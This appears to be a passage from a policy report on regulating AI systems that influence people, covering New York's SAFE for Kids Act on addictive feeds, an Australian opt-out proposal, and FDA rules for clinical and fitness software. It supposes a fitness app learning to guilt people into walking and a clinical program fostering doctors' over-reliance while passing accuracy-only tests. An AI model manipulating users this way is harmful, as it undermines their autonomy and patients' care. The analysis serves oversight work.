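New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, prohibits platforms from showing anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law counts a feed as addictive if it selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device, with some exceptions, such as posts from accounts the user chose to follow. This definition doesn't require proof of addiction. The state's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the ban takes effect 180 days after the final rules.

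Intent and training method are therefore irrelevant. The law bars a system from using a child's data, which prevents it from tailoring its influence to her. It would not cover a feed that ranked posts by overall popularity. Once a parent consents, the law does not limit what the feed may learn.

Australia has proposed letting users opt out of personalised feeds. An opt-out works whether or not the influence was intended, but it leaves the feed on for everyone who does nothing. People whose habits the feed has already strengthened may be among the least likely to switch it off.

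### American rules for health software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that helps health professionals make decisions. To be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or certain medical signals, and it must let professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in guidance last revised in January 2026.

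A program like the AI Clinician would have difficulty meeting the last condition, because its advice depends on 750 states and thousands of past admissions, which a doctor treating septic shock cannot review at the bedside. The condition also concerns how the makers intend doctors to use the software, so software could formally meet it even if doctors came to depend on the advice. Such dependence is the most likely form of unintended influence in a hospital. In the experiments on treatment advice, doctors' opinions of an explanation did not predict how far they followed the program.

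A device that keeps learning may come to differ from the version the FDA reviewed. Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

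Such a plan could catch learned influence if its tests measured how often doctors override the advice and what happens to patients when they do. If the tests measured only the software's accuracy, a new version that made doctors less careful could pass.

Most walking apps avoid this scrutiny. Under the same 2016 law, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease is not a medical device. PEARL would probably fall into this category, but an app that claimed to treat diabetes would not. If a general fitness app learned to use guilt to get people to walk, that would not trigger an FDA review.
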